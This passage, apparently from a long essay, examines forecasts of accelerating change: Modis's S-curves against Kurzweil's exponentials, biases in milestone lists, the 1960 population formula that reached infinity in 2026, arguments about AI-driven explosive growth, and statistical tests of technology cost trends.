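Here α sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the date of the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential *M* exp(α(*t* − *t*₀)). If *p* is the share of the ceiling reached, *X*/*M*, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at the midpoint.

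Modis assumes that people can tell an exponential from an S-curve once the gap between them reaches 15%. At that point the ceiling is between seven and eight times the current level. People may notice the difference later than that, because a forecaster fits the exponential to the data and the fitted curve partly follows the slowdown. In Modis's example of cumulative US oil production, an exponential fit the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, and by 1951 production had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

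We can infer very little about a trend's ceiling while its growth still looks exponential. The ceiling could be eight times the current level or a billion times. Modis nevertheless concludes that the technologies in Kurzweil's book can grow only about tenfold more, because he assumes that nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society. He compares this to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat and larger animals can trample until it reaches about a tenth of its full height.

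Computing fits that premise poorly. Computers were already guiding spacecraft and running company accounts in the 1960s. According to Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a calculation on a typical machine then fell by a factor of about 250 million by the early 2000s. A technology can evidently change society after only a tiny fraction of its eventual growth.

Modis also estimates the ceiling from the lifetimes of successive products. In his model, the small S-curves are longest around the middle of the large one and shorter towards both ends. If products start to replace each other three times as fast as they used to, he infers that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Among versions of Microsoft Windows, XP had lasted longest and the next two versions only a little over half as long, so he judged Windows to be 69% to 80% exhausted and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s.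 But Windows 10 then lasted six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP had.

Kurzweil takes ever shorter intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration, whereas Modis takes ever shorter product lifetimes as a sign of exhaustion. Either can be right. Faster replacement means faster progress if each new product doubles performance, but progress may be running out if each one adds less than the last. To tell the difference, we have to measure how much each replacement improves performance as well as how often replacements arrive.

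A ceiling could also come from demand. Modis points out that drivers no longer want faster cars and nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator. He expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before it reaches physical limits. There is no sign of this yet in spending on AI chips, which has risen steeply since 2023.

### Building the milestone charts

Kurzweil extends the argument from computing to all of history with charts of turning points, from the origin of life to the computer. His chart of "canonical milestones" uses the list that Modis compiled.

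Modis collected 15 timelines of important events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". He acknowledges that only 12 were independent, that one had no dates until he added them, and that another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Modis sorted the 302 events in the timelines into time buckets on a logarithmic scale and treated each cluster of events as one milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a cluster he dated to 1995, which contains the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

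To measure change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. His *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) assumes that all the milestones are about equally important, which makes the change a constant divided by the time until the next milestone. The Industrial Revolution is dated 223 years before 2000, and the next milestone, a cluster of modern physics, electricity, cars and aircraft, is dated 100 years before 2000, a gap of 123 years. The cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the next milestone, the internet. By this formula, the DNA cluster introduced 2.7 times as much change as the Industrial Revolution.

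That result comes entirely from how the listed events are spaced. Adding a recent event shortens the waits between events and makes the measured change larger. The method assumes that all the events are equally important, so if the recent ones are less important, the acceleration is partly an artefact.

### Why recent events crowd the list

Modis himself concedes that the pattern in his data would appear even if its only cause were that people know more about recent events and forget less important ones as time passes. When an acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

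The list is spaced as we would expect if people remembered fewer events per century the further back they looked. Up to the 1950 milestone, each entry is on average about 2.1 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before it, which gives about three milestones for every factor of ten in age. Someone who names three turning points from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, three from between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on back to the Big Bang will get a chart like Kurzweil's whether or not history has sped up. Sorting the events into logarithmic buckets encourages the same spacing.

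Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found a formula for it. He divided one by the number of years until the next milestone to get a rate, and fitted

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the calendar year. In words, each milestone arrives after about half of the time remaining until 2029. This is a hyperbola, not an exponential, and it reaches infinity in 2029. The fit explains 99.9% of the variation, which sounds better than it is, because the dates and the rates both come from the same list and both vary by a factor of more than 100 million. The date 2029 depends on the last few entries. If we apply the formula to single waits, the one after the Industrial Revolution gives 2030, the next gives 2003 and the one after that gives 2042. Korotayev himself does not expect a runaway in 2029. He thinks it more likely that the pace of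 change will begin to slow around then.

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist choosing points just as freely could list Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, and predict the end of space exploration. Lanier could also plot American independence, the Civil War, votes for women and the civil rights movement as an accelerating growth of empathy that should have reached a singularity around 1969. Without denying that such trends existed, he argues that history contains many local and limited exponential processes, such as the race among dinosaurs to grow bigger, and that they do not form a single curve.

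Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by saying that he plotted lists drawn up by other people, which clears him of picking the events by hand. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, working in Moscow from different sources and unaware of Modis's list, compiled a similar one, and Korotayev's formula fits it with a date of 2027, so one man's taste cannot explain the pattern. But Panov, Modis and the people who drew up the other timelines all lived at about the same time, and if everyone remembers the recent past best, even independent lists will share that bias.

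Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which is that an exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off. Wherever the chart ends, the last stretch looks nearly vertical on a linear scale and the earlier stretch looks flat. Kurzweil's milestone chart plots years before the present on a logarithmic horizontal axis, and he stopped his line some decades short of today. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have placed the singularity in 1800.

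Kelly is right about exponentials, and Kurzweil concedes in his 2001 essay that the curve has no mathematical break and only appears to have one to people living through it. Kelly's objection is weaker against a hyperbola. If milestones were objective facts and followed Korotayev's formula, Franklin would have calculated a date near 2029. He would have arrived at 1800 only if he had ranked the events of his own lifetime as generously as we rank ours. The objection also doesn't apply to Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence, because he derived them from his fitted curve for computing power, not from the milestones.

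### Modis's forecasts and their results

S-curves are more useful if they can predict, and Modis has made enough forecasts with them to test whether they do. One of his best was about AIDS in the United States. In the late 1980s, some people feared that the disease threatened human survival. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data up to 1988 and expected AIDS deaths to level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s. They did level off there, then fell after 1995 as better drugs arrived.

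His forecast that the internet's rapid growth was ending was much less accurate. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a slow decade before a new S-curve could begin. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that about 6 billion people, nearly three-quarters of the world's population, were online in 2025. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the EU, about 70% of people elsewhere were online.

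Microchips also outgrew Modis's ceiling. He predicted that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would rise at most eightfold from its level around 2012 and level off by the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. Graphics chips are a different product from microprocessors, but manufacturers make both with the same methods.

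In the AIDS case the curve was already bending by 1988, and in the others Modis took a pause or an expected limit for the final ceiling. His theory of nested curves allows for new growth after a pause, but a forecaster can't use it to tell which pause is the last.

### Whether AI counts as a milestone

The milestone list allows a direct test of the two views. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the change per milestone. The exponential implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve implied one in 2033 and another in 2078. Looking back after twenty years, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* gives the exponential's first three dates as 2008, 2015 and 2018 and reports that no milestone came.

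His curve rises faster than an ordinary exponential because change grows by a constant factor with each milestone, rather than each year. Each wait is about 2.1 times shorter than the last, so the waits add up to a finite time. Kurzweil's written claim is milder, that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. But if we start from the 45-year wait between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, even that rate implies about eight more between 1995 and 2026. To count eight, we would have to treat events such as the smartphone and gene editing as equal to the Industrial Revolution.

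AI has a stronger claim than those, because models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person days. Modis wrote in 2012 that the internet's significance became clear while it was spreading, and the same is true of AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he has since come to count AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the internet.

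That decision counts against both of the curves he fitted. If we date the milestone to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it came 13 years after the first date the exponential predicted and 11 years before the first date the S-curve predicted. The last three gaps between milestones would then be 50, 45 and 27 years, which still suggests acceleration, but much less than the runaway formula implies.

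Modis (2026), however, still holds in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* that novelty may soon begin to slow. With AI on his list of milestones, he expects the next one around 2050 to 2052, whereas his earlier curve had put the second new milestone in 2078. Although his dates have moved decades earlier, the predicted peak remains close to the present, much as Kelly says the singularity does.

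Nobody has the authority to decide what counts as a milestone, and the judgment may change over time. An observer in 1910 could have counted electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane as four milestones in a few decades. Modis, writing in 2000, merged them into one. A historian in 2100 might do the same with the internet and AI, and the acceleration between them would disappear from the chart.

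## The population formula that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

World population is a better test of hyperbolic growth than a list of milestones, because governments count people, while milestones have to be judged for importance. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

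### From cooperation to infinity

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his colleagues started from the usual equation for a population of *N* individuals, in which *a* is the growth rate (births minus deaths per individual per year):

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

A constant *a* gives exponential growth. Among animals such as fruit flies in milk bottles, *a* falls as crowding increases, which gives an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. As their numbers grow, they can form larger and more effective coalitions against the dangers of nature, so their growth rate should rise too:

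*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants. Substituting this into the first equation gives d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*), and the solution is

*N* = *K*/τ^*k*

where τ is the number of years left until the end date and *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and an end date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%.

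Because *k* is close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by τ, the number of years left. The growth rate is *k*/τ, about 1% a year with a century left and 10% with a decade left. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

The exact day was a joke, since the calculated date of 2026.87 fell on von Foerster's birthday, 13 November, but had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors still defended the mathematics. They calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the end date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

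They also ran the formula backwards, which gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. A hyperbola shrinks too slowly towards the past to describe all of human history, so the formula could apply to only part of it.

### Right for thirty years

The table compares the formula with UN estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula's error |
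|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% |

For three decades the formula's estimates were slightly too low. It implied that the population would double from 2.8 billion in 1960 to 5.6 billion by about 1994, and the world did have 5.6 billion people by then. The formula predicted another doubling, to 11.2 billion, by about 2010, but this did not happen.

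Few demographers had expected the formula to last that long. Two years after the paper, Harold Dorn wrote that the prediction would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Critics also pointed out that a population cannot double faster than a baby can develop, though the formula required such fast doubling only from about the middle of 2025. In the meantime, it did better than the experts' projections. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus's *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

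But the formula's success was partly luck. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The real growth rate was then a little over 2% a year, and it has since fallen to about 1%. Under the formula, the rate would have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The real population started above the curve and at first grew faster, so the totals stayed close to the formula for about thirty years after the growth rate stopped rising.

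This explains why researchers date the failure so differently. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) looked at growth rates and found that the formula fits about 290 years of the industrial era, but that the pattern has run in reverse for the last six decades. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern compared total populations and put the break around 1993.

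If a population grows hyperbolically, one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted this with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The line was straight only from about 1700 to 2000, and if extended it would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a much slower growth curve, and the number of people added each year quadrupled when the faster growth began. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

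After 2000, the line bends away from zero. Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a symmetrical curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate for 2026 already exceeds that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. For the population to fall as he predicts, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026). Yakovenko's curve no longer reaches infinity, but he still derived it from mathematics rather than from what is known about how many children people will have.

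### Why the growth rate fell

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that population growth sped up mainly because fewer people died, especially in childhood, not because people had ever more children. Falling mortality can't keep speeding up growth, because fewer deaths are left to prevent. If 40 of every 100 children die young, saving them all increases the number of survivors by two-thirds, but if four die, saving them increases it by only 4%.

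Birth rates then fell as well. Parents had fewer children once most of them survived, and schooling, city life and contraception also reduced births. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

Cohen had published a model in 1995 that covers both the acceleration and the slowdown. In it, each additional person changes the number of people the Earth can support by *c*. If *c* is above 1, each additional person makes room for more than one person, and growth can become hyperbolic. If *c* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *c* is below 1, it follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues in effect assumed that *c* would stay above 1. But the model is about how many people the Earth can support, and growth slowed while there was still room, because parents wanted smaller families.

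### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the cooperation argument a more precise mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so if each person is equally likely to invent something, a world with twice as many people will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed that, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive, until income per person fell back to subsistence.

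In symbols, let *A* be the level of technology and *g* a constant. Technology improves at a speed proportional to the number of people and to what they already know:

d*A*/d*t* = *gNA*

Output is *AN*^α, where α is less than 1 because more people have to share the same land. If output per person stays at subsistence, *N* must be proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − α)). The population then grows at the rate *gN*/(1 − α), which is proportional to the population itself, as in the 1960 formula with *k* = 1.

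Kremer's equation for technology has the same form as Kurzweil's equation for knowledge, with people in place of dollars. But Kurzweil's spending grew at a fixed rate, whereas in Kremer's model technology increases the population, which speeds up technology, so the formula reaches infinity.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The Old World had the most people and by 1500 the best technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out. The model predicts this order, and the comparison doesn't depend on exact ancient populations. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate.

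The same mathematics can describe hype. Yakovenko models population and the achievements of civilisation with two equations in which each speeds up the other's growth. He notes that the finance researchers Fulvio Corsi and Didier Sornette used the same equations for speculative bubbles, with an asset's price in place of achievements and the money invested in it in place of population. We therefore can't tell from a hyperbolic curve, like Kurzweil's, whether enthusiasm is behind it.

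In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas and ideas support more people. The second link broke as incomes rose above subsistence and people used the gains to live better and had fewer children, a change that Kremer included in the full version of his model. The blogger Scott Alexander dates the break to around 1960 in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio, and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Ediev also thinks that the old formula may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, though one that could not keep accelerating growth indefinitely.

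### One hyperbola or several phases

Output kept growing after population growth slowed, so some researchers look for hyperbolic growth in world output instead. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman used estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE to fit a growth model that includes random shocks. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. Output in recent decades has grown more slowly than his model predicted. We would expect this if greater wealth no longer leads to larger populations, because most of his data come from the millennia when it did.

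Robin Hanson offered a rival account in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), arguing that the economy has grown exponentially in separate phases, each much faster than the last. Output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Over a long enough period, this pattern resembles a hyperbola. But if growth were hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up, whereas in Hanson's account it can stay steady for a long time and then jump. Another jump as large as either of the earlier ones would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, but two past jumps are very little evidence for a third.

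The historical evidence suggests that population growth came in phases. Yakovenko's graph has a sharp bend around 1700. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found that the population stayed near 200 million for more than 500 years in Roman times. According to Birchenall, someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

All of these comparisons rely on poor data. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane titled a 2023 article *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. Many ancient figures are guesses, and if a scholar fills a gap by assuming smooth growth, others will find a smooth curve in the data. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that the figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration before the modern era. They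 may reflect only a single change from slow to fast growth around the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for hyperbolic population growth is therefore strongest for about 1700 to 1960, a much shorter period than the two thousand years covered in the 1960 paper.

### Whether AI workers could restore the loop

If AI could do most kinds of work, extra output could once again pay for extra workers. Companies would spend the proceeds on chips and electricity to run more copies of their AI systems, and use some of those copies to develop better technology. People may have fewer children as they grow richer, but a company that profits from AI has a reason to buy more of it.

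Suppose every $100 of AI workers and equipment produces $30 of output a year, and the owners reinvest half of it. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows by 15% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each $100, the stock grows by 30% a year. The growth rate rises with technology, as in Kremer's model, and the AI workers do the research that improves the technology. How far the growth rate rises also depends on whether new ideas become harder to find.

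Tom Davidson set out this case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at the recent rate of about 3%.

Davidson also discussed the main objection, that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back the rest. If a worker makes a product in ten equally long steps, and AI does nine of them instantly while the worker still does the tenth at the old speed, output rises tenfold at most. A tenfold rise still equals nearly nine years of growth at 30% a year, so bottlenecks of this kind limit how far a boom can go but don't rule one out.

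In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was replacing other inputs across the economy. If it were, productivity growth should speed up and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. But his data predate today's AI systems, so they show only that earlier computers did not start such a process.

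In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow adoption, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think anyone could be highly confident of it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built past automation into a growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Growth accelerated in their model, but slowly, because the tasks that people still performed held back the rest.

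The disagreement is mostly about how many essential tasks will stay with people, and for how long. If AI and robots could do all of them, the human bottleneck would disappear, leaving limits such as energy, raw materials and the time experiments take.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the population data. They treat human population growth as a possible model for AI growth and infer that general constraints will prevent a singularity in both. The comparison is weak. Population growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families, not because the planet was full, so any limit on AI growth would need a different cause. Birchenall's warning is more modest and easier to defend. He says in Tiroler Tageszeitung that current rates of progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

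### Whether the warning defeated itself

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, called for action to prevent the outcome it predicted. It predicted that technology would keep everyone fed, so that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To avoid this, it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. According to its calculations, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to an average of just over two children per family.

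The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily that the world began to do what von Foerster and colleagues recommended. His *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* suggests that von Foerster was betting on women's freedom to control their own fertility, and that events proved him right.

The paper could have been right about the remedy without causing anyone to adopt it. To call the forecast self-defeating in Merton's sense, we would need evidence that birth rates would have fallen less without it. A large effect is unlikely because the growth rate peaked within a few years of publication, too soon for one article to have changed family size around the world. Birth rates also fell in countries with very different population policies. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that they would probably have fallen even without China's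 one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations. If those campaigns had little effect on the long-term trend, a paper in *Science* probably had even less.

People acted on the forecast, though not always in ways that would slow population growth. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, the forecast was used to argue that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth. Wider access to abortion could have reduced births in the United States, but the paper was at most one influence among many.

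Other warnings more plausibly prevented what they predicted. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports on a conference in Vienna on the day the formula reached infinity, where speakers discussed the damage to the ozone layer. Those warnings came with evidence of harm and a way to prevent it, and governments acted together to cut the pollution. The population paper also proposed a remedy, but hundreds of millions of families made the decisions, and most of them had probably never heard of von Foerster.

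## How fast technologies improve and how much research that takes

World population stopped following a hyperbola within a few decades, but the costs of many technologies have fallen at a fairly steady percentage rate for much longer. Kurzweil based his law mainly on computing, one of the fastest-improving technologies on record. Data on other technologies show that exponential improvement is common but usually much slower. In the cases that economists have studied closely, keeping up the pace has also taken more and more research.

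### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about chips. Researchers have generalized it to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

*p* = *p*₀ exp(μ*t*)

Here *p* is the cost after *t* years, *p*₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years.

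Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It links cost to experience instead of time:

*p* = *p*₁*x*^ω

In this formula *x* is cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, *p*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative number. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^ω. If ω is −0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

Under Wright's law, a factory that stops producing also stops getting cheaper, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with the calendar. Yet the two laws make the same prediction when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate *r*, then *x* = *x*₀ exp(*rt*), and Wright's law becomes

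*p* = *p*₀ exp(ω*rt*)

This is Moore's law with μ = ω*r*. If cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.30 a year, it doubles every 2.3 years, and an ω of −0.32 gives a μ of about −0.10, as in the first example. To tell the laws apart, we need a period in which the growth rate of production changed.

Which law is right matters for the hype objection. If Wright's law describes a real cause, enthusiasm that brings in more orders makes the product cheaper sooner, and the savings remain after the enthusiasm fades. If costs fall only with time, the extra orders don't affect them.

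### Testing the trend on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them. The other 13 included crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The price of coal had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the price of solar modules fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

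They modelled the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

In a random walk model, the cost changes each year by its usual amount, μ, plus a random shock, *n*, whose effect lasts. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treats any departure from it as temporary. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, a forecaster using the random walk starts from the higher price next year and does not expect it to return to the old line.

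Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data. They took a technology's six most recent yearly costs as of a given past year, worked out the average change and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Then they compared the forecast with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

A 10% error is large for milk, whose price hardly fluctuates, and small for memory chips. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the size of that technology's usual yearly fluctuations. In those units, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from *m* yearly changes, is

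((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first fraction corrects for estimating the fluctuations from only a few years of data. In the second bracket, τ represents the error from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/*m* represents the error from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes, the two errors are equal after five years. After 20 years, the misjudged trend contributes four times as much as the shocks. A longer record would reduce the error from the trend, but not the error from future shocks.

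The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this persistence and chose its value to match the errors, which partly guaranteed the agreement in size but not the agreement across all 20 horizons. At long horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could have been due to chance.

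The forecasters in the test used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which real forecasters cannot do. Someone in the 1960s would not have known to leave out nuclear power. Experts did not know either, and for several decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. The results are good evidence that an established downward trend will continue for a while, but weaker evidence that a new technology will have one. Many of the records also cover only 10 to 20 years, which is often too short to distinguish an exponential from the early part of an S-curve.

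The random walk has not become the standard forecasting method. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extended trends into the future and found that they used a wide variety of techniques, none generally accepted as the best.

### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Using 33 yearly changes, they estimated a μ of −0.10 and yearly fluctuations of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

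0.82 × exp(−0.10 × 17) = 0.15

or 15 cents. Once we allow for persistent shocks, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.03, which makes the 95% range a factor of about 7.6 in either direction. The table gives the same calculation for two earlier years, with all prices in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
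| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The top of the range hardly moves in 17 years because the uncertainty grows almost as fast as the expected price falls. The range is especially wide because solar prices deviated far from their trend in the early 2000s. In 2013 an investor could have been fairly sure that panels would be cheaper by 2030, but not how much cheaper. Prices of 5 cents and 42 cents are both about one standard deviation from the middle forecast, and they would have very different effects on the electricity industry.

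Fast-improving technologies are usually harder to forecast, so the trends that attract the most excitement tend to have the widest error ranges. Across the 53 technologies, the size of the yearly fluctuations was roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement, plus a small constant.

### The same test for experience curves

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. They estimated how much costs had changed with cumulative production, then used that relationship to forecast later costs from later production. Wright's law and Moore's law performed about equally well, mainly because cumulative production of most products had grown smoothly and exponentially.

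They also showed that if production grows by the same percentage every year, the two laws have identical expected errors. When growth varies from year to year, a researcher can see whether costs follow production and can estimate ω more precisely. The best evidence about Wright's law would therefore come from industries with booms and slumps, but few of the products in the data had them.

The tie may overstate how well Wright's law forecasts, because Lafond and colleagues used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. They did this to test the method and compare it with forecasts based on time alone. They consider Moore's law more convenient and just as good for predicting costs at a given date when nothing unusual happens. Wright's law is separately useful for estimating how a policy of buying more of something would change its cost.

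That use requires production to cause the fall in cost, but falling costs may instead cause production to rise. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, which would produce the same curve even if manufacturers learned nothing from making it. Lafond and colleagues also cite research that found exponentially falling costs in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

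In another explanation they cite, from Sinclair and colleagues in 2000, a company that has sold many units expects to sell many more, so it has more reason to invest in research that lowers the cost of each one. If this is right, expectations help produce the learning curve even when nobody exaggerates.

### Most technologies improve slowly

The technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved at very different rates. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages and halving times.

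| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

All seven trends are exponential, but only the first three resemble the world Kurzweil describes. In 35 years the cost of milk halves once, while the cost of a transistor halves about 25 times, falling more than 30-million-fold.

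Researchers have directly measured improvement rates for only a few dozen technologies. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted all US patents into 1,757 domains to estimate the rest. Each domain contains inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. The technologies with reliable measurements accounted for less than 15% of patents, so the team had to predict the other rates from the patents.

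Researchers predicted how fast each technology domain improves by measuring how central its patents are, on average, in the network of patents that cite one another, according to MIT News. The predicted rates run from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% a year for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Integrated circuits improve by 42% a year, and most of the domains that improve faster are based on software and algorithms.

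These figures depend on the link between patents and improvement being the same in unmeasured fields as in measured ones. They also count every field equally, however small its market. But like the cost data, they show that computing is exceptional. They also show that the number of patents in a field is a poor guide to how fast it improves, since some fields with many patents improve slowly.

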